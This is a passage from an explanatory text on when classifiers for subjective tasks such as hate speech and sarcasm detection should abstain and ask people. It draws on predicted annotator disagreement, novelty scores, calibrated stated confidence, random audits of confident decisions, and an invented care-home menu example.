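3. The system measures the distance between the two distributions and, in most versions, adds the entropy of the base classifier's probabilities.
4. It answers if the total is below a threshold and otherwise abstains.

One distance they tried is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences. Here are three invented posts with two classes.

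| Post | Classifier's probability of "hateful" | Estimated vote share | Distance | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| People disagree, classifier is confident | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| People disagree, classifier is uncertain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.4 on the total, the system answers only the first post. If it used the distance alone, it would also answer the third, because the classifier matches the crowd on that post even though the crowd is divided.

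Each post had only one to five votes, too few to train a crowd estimator on directly, so Khurana and colleagues trained a small network to imitate each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts in other datasets, then combined the networks' predictions. For sentence pairs, they trained a single estimator on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per pair.

The table shows each method's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions. For Crowd-Calibrator, it gives the score of the best version on each dataset. All the datasets except the first and ChaosNLI were new to both the classifier and the crowd estimator.

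| Test data | Softmax confidence | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.556 | 0.830 |
| Sentence pairs, ChaosNLI | 0.672 | 0.756 |
| Sentence pairs, ANLI | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| Sentence pairs, WANLI | 0.629 | 0.635 |

At 80% accuracy, Crowd-Calibrator could answer 76% of the ChaosNLI items, compared with 62% for softmax confidence. The comparison favours Crowd-Calibrator somewhat, because its crowd estimator had trained on other ChaosNLI items and the base classifier had not. Choosing the best version of the method for each dataset also favours it. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label, so the experiment shows that estimated votes can help to catch errors, but it does not measure how many disputed items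 the system abstained on.

Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) show in *RA-DPO* that the benefit of using annotator agreement depends heavily on how well it is estimated. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to detect sexism in social media posts, each labelled by six people, and combined its softmax confidence with annotator agreement and a measure of token uncertainty. When the model answered half of the posts, its accuracy was 87.9% using confidence alone and 96.2% using the combined score with the real agreement. Accuracy was only 88.7% when agreement was predicted from the text, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the real agreement.

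The 96.2% isn't achievable in deployment, since it requires six people's answers to every post. Part of it also comes from skipping posts with a 3–3 vote, which have no majority to predict. Confidence alone did better than the combined score on two smaller models and reached 95.1% on a version of GPT-4o with ordinary fine-tuning, so predicted agreement does not always improve on a good confidence score.

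### Stated confidence on subjective texts

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, instead trained language models to write a confidence score that matches the vote share. For each text, the model gives a label, an explanation and a score between 0.5 and 1. An abstention threshold would apply to this score, not to a softmax probability.

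In the first of two training phases, the model imitates examples whose explanations GPT-4o wrote with access to the votes. Items on which people agree count more towards learning the label, with a weight of 0.6 for a unanimous item and 0.2 for a 60–40 item. Disputed items count more towards learning the explanation, which should mention why people might disagree.

In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each item, and reinforcement learning favours those with above-average rewards. One part of the reward is 1 minus the gap between the stated confidence and the vote share. On a 60–40 item, if the model picks the majority label, this part is 0.70 for a confidence of 0.9 and 0.95 for a confidence of 0.65. The other part depends on the quality of the explanation.

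The table shows the average gap between the model's probabilities and the vote shares for Qwen-3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Trained on majority labels | Explanations and confidence added | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Positive or negative emotion | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Offensiveness | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |

Most of the improvement came from adding explanations and confidence to the training examples, and the rest of the method added a little. Accuracy was slightly higher than with majority labels on all three tasks. Lu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between the probability of one class and the share of people who chose it. These overstate how well the model detects disagreement, because a model that usually picks the majority label scores well even if its confidence never changes.

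### A rule with two signals

Predicted disagreement is least reliable on new kinds of item, so a system also needs a novelty signal, such as feature density. Consider the care home again, now with a network that reads descriptions of menus. Its novelty score is the share of past menus that were less unusual than the current one. A second model, trained on residents' votes, predicts what share of them would object. The system applies this rule:

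1. If novelty is above 0.95, ask five residents, whatever the predicted share of objectors.
2. Otherwise, if the model predicts that more than 20% would object, ask a larger panel.
3. Otherwise, decide automatically, provided softmax confidence is above 0.8.

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Menu | Novelty | Would object | Predicted to object | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and agreed | Chicken and vegetables | 0.30 | 3% | 4% | Decide |
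| Familiar and disputed | Wine with dinner | 0.40 | 40% | 35% | Ask a panel |
| New and agreed | A new kind of bean | 0.98 | 3% | 5% | Ask five residents |
| New and disputed | Cultured meat | 0.99 | 50% | 5% | Ask five residents |

The rule keeps the confidence threshold because the system can still misjudge the chicken menu, for example by misreading its nutritional value. The system would also decide the wine menu automatically if the model predicted that only 15% would object. When the system does ask the panel, the answers show how people are divided, but no score can determine whether the home should offer both options, follow the majority or give some objections more weight.

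The system can't tell which of the two new menus is disputed, so it has to ask several people about both. If half the residents object to cultured meat, five randomly chosen residents will all give the same answer only 6% of the time. If 20% object, all five will agree 33% of the time, so a smaller minority is easier to miss. The five answers about the bean menu turn out to be unnecessary, but they can be added to the training data.

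The most serious remaining error occurs when the network gives the cultured-meat menu nearly the same features as the chicken menu, because then neither signal makes the system ask anyone.

### Few votes, and whose votes

When people divide 60–40 on an item, three votes will be unanimous 28% of the time and five votes 9% of the time. A network can average out this noise across many similar items, but not for rare kinds of items. The evidence on how many votes are enough is mixed. Soft labels helped with six or seven votes per item on digit and politeness tasks, while Khurana and colleagues recommend about 100 where possible.

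Collecting more information from each person can reduce the number of people needed. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people for the most likely class of an image and its probability, optionally a second class, and any classes they could rule out. Labels from about six people per image trained classifiers roughly as well as simple votes from 51. But each response took about 32 seconds instead of 1.8, so the total time per image was about 192 seconds for six people, compared with 92 seconds for 51.

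Such probabilities also mix personal doubt with disagreement. A resident who is certain that cultured meat is wrong would report 100%, which gives no information about the residents who welcome it. Collins and colleagues partly addressed this by asking people to consider how 100 other workers might respond.

A predicted vote share describes only the people who supplied the votes, and the predictions may be more accurate for some of them than for others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings of texts, using 46 datasets. The algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others. They did not do significantly worse for people who had supplied fewer ratings, so collecting more answers from dissenters may not close the gap. Some of the gap may come from careless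 annotators, who disagree with others and are also hard to predict.

Details about the annotators can help. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a model predicted people's ratings of sentiment much more accurately when its input included facts such as the annotator's age and the region where they grew up. A model given only the text can't distinguish between annotators who would rate it differently. If the care home trained its predictor on votes from younger online workers, it could predict those workers' votes accurately but still be wrong about the residents.

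### Predicting disputes that nobody has recorded

A disagreement predictor is itself a network that learns from past items, and it tends to miss the sharpest disputes. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, predicted the spread of ratings for offensive, hateful and toxic texts. The rank correlation with the real spread was about 0.3 to 0.45. They also measured polarisation with an opposition index:

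index = 2 · min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) · (1 − share of middle ratings)

The index is 1 when half the annotators give low ratings and half give high ones. For texts with an actual index near 1, the predicted index was typically about 0.4, so a system that asked people only when the prediction exceeded 0.5 would miss many of these texts. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such texts were too rare to learn from, that stray votes made some look more polarised than they were, and that some disputes depend on the annotators rather than the text.

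Predictions also get worse when the task changes. On sarcasm, Lu and colleagues' model missed the vote shares by an average of 0.146 when trained on sarcasm and 0.265 when trained on offensiveness. When the model was trained on sarcasm and tested on offensiveness, its correlation with the votes was 0.53, below the 0.58 of the original model with no special training. Crowd-Calibrator's good results on unfamiliar datasets are evidence against this pattern, although those datasets still concerned hate speech.

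A large language model might do better on a new option because it was trained on people's arguments about similar things. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict votes on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. On divided items, asking a model directly what share of people would say "yes" worked better than counting its repeated answers in 98% of comparisons. A system meant to detect disagreement should therefore ask the model about other people instead of relying on how consistently it answers.

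On divided items, reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, came closer to the votes than comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample of items, most of which were less divided, they came closer in 62%. Ni and colleagues warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models where disagreement matters. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

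### Asking people about confident decisions

Every method so far can fail without warning when its model doesn't detect a dispute. Asking people about a random sample of the system's confident decisions avoids this problem, because the sample doesn't depend on any score.

Suppose the system makes 10,000 confident decisions a month. The operators choose 300 at random and ask five people about each. At 30 seconds per answer, this takes 12.5 hours. Asking five people about every decision would take 417. If people press the wrong button 2% of the time, about 29 of the 300 decisions will show some dissent even if nobody really disagrees. Asking 20 more people about each of these takes about five more hours. If the original dissent was only a mistake, usually no more than one or two of the 20 will object, but if people are divided 60–40, about eight will.

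If the audit finds no real disputes, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.1% of the high-confidence decisions divide people 60–40 or more evenly. If it finds many, they can lower the level of predicted disagreement that triggers abstention or stop automating that kind of decision.

A random audit is poor at finding rare cases. If only one of the 10,000 menus contained cultured meat, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it. Operators can therefore use part of the budget to check unusual items and decisions with serious consequences. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) supports considering what an answer would change. In its experiments, selecting cases for human input only by predicted disagreement with the AI worked less well than rules that also included how much each answer would improve the final prediction. Those experiments concerned disagreement between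 an AI and a person, but people can also disagree strongly with each other about details that hardly affect a decision.

An audit usually happens after the decision has taken effect. That may be acceptable for a menu, which the home can change the following week, but an irreversible decision such as allocating a kidney requires asking people first.
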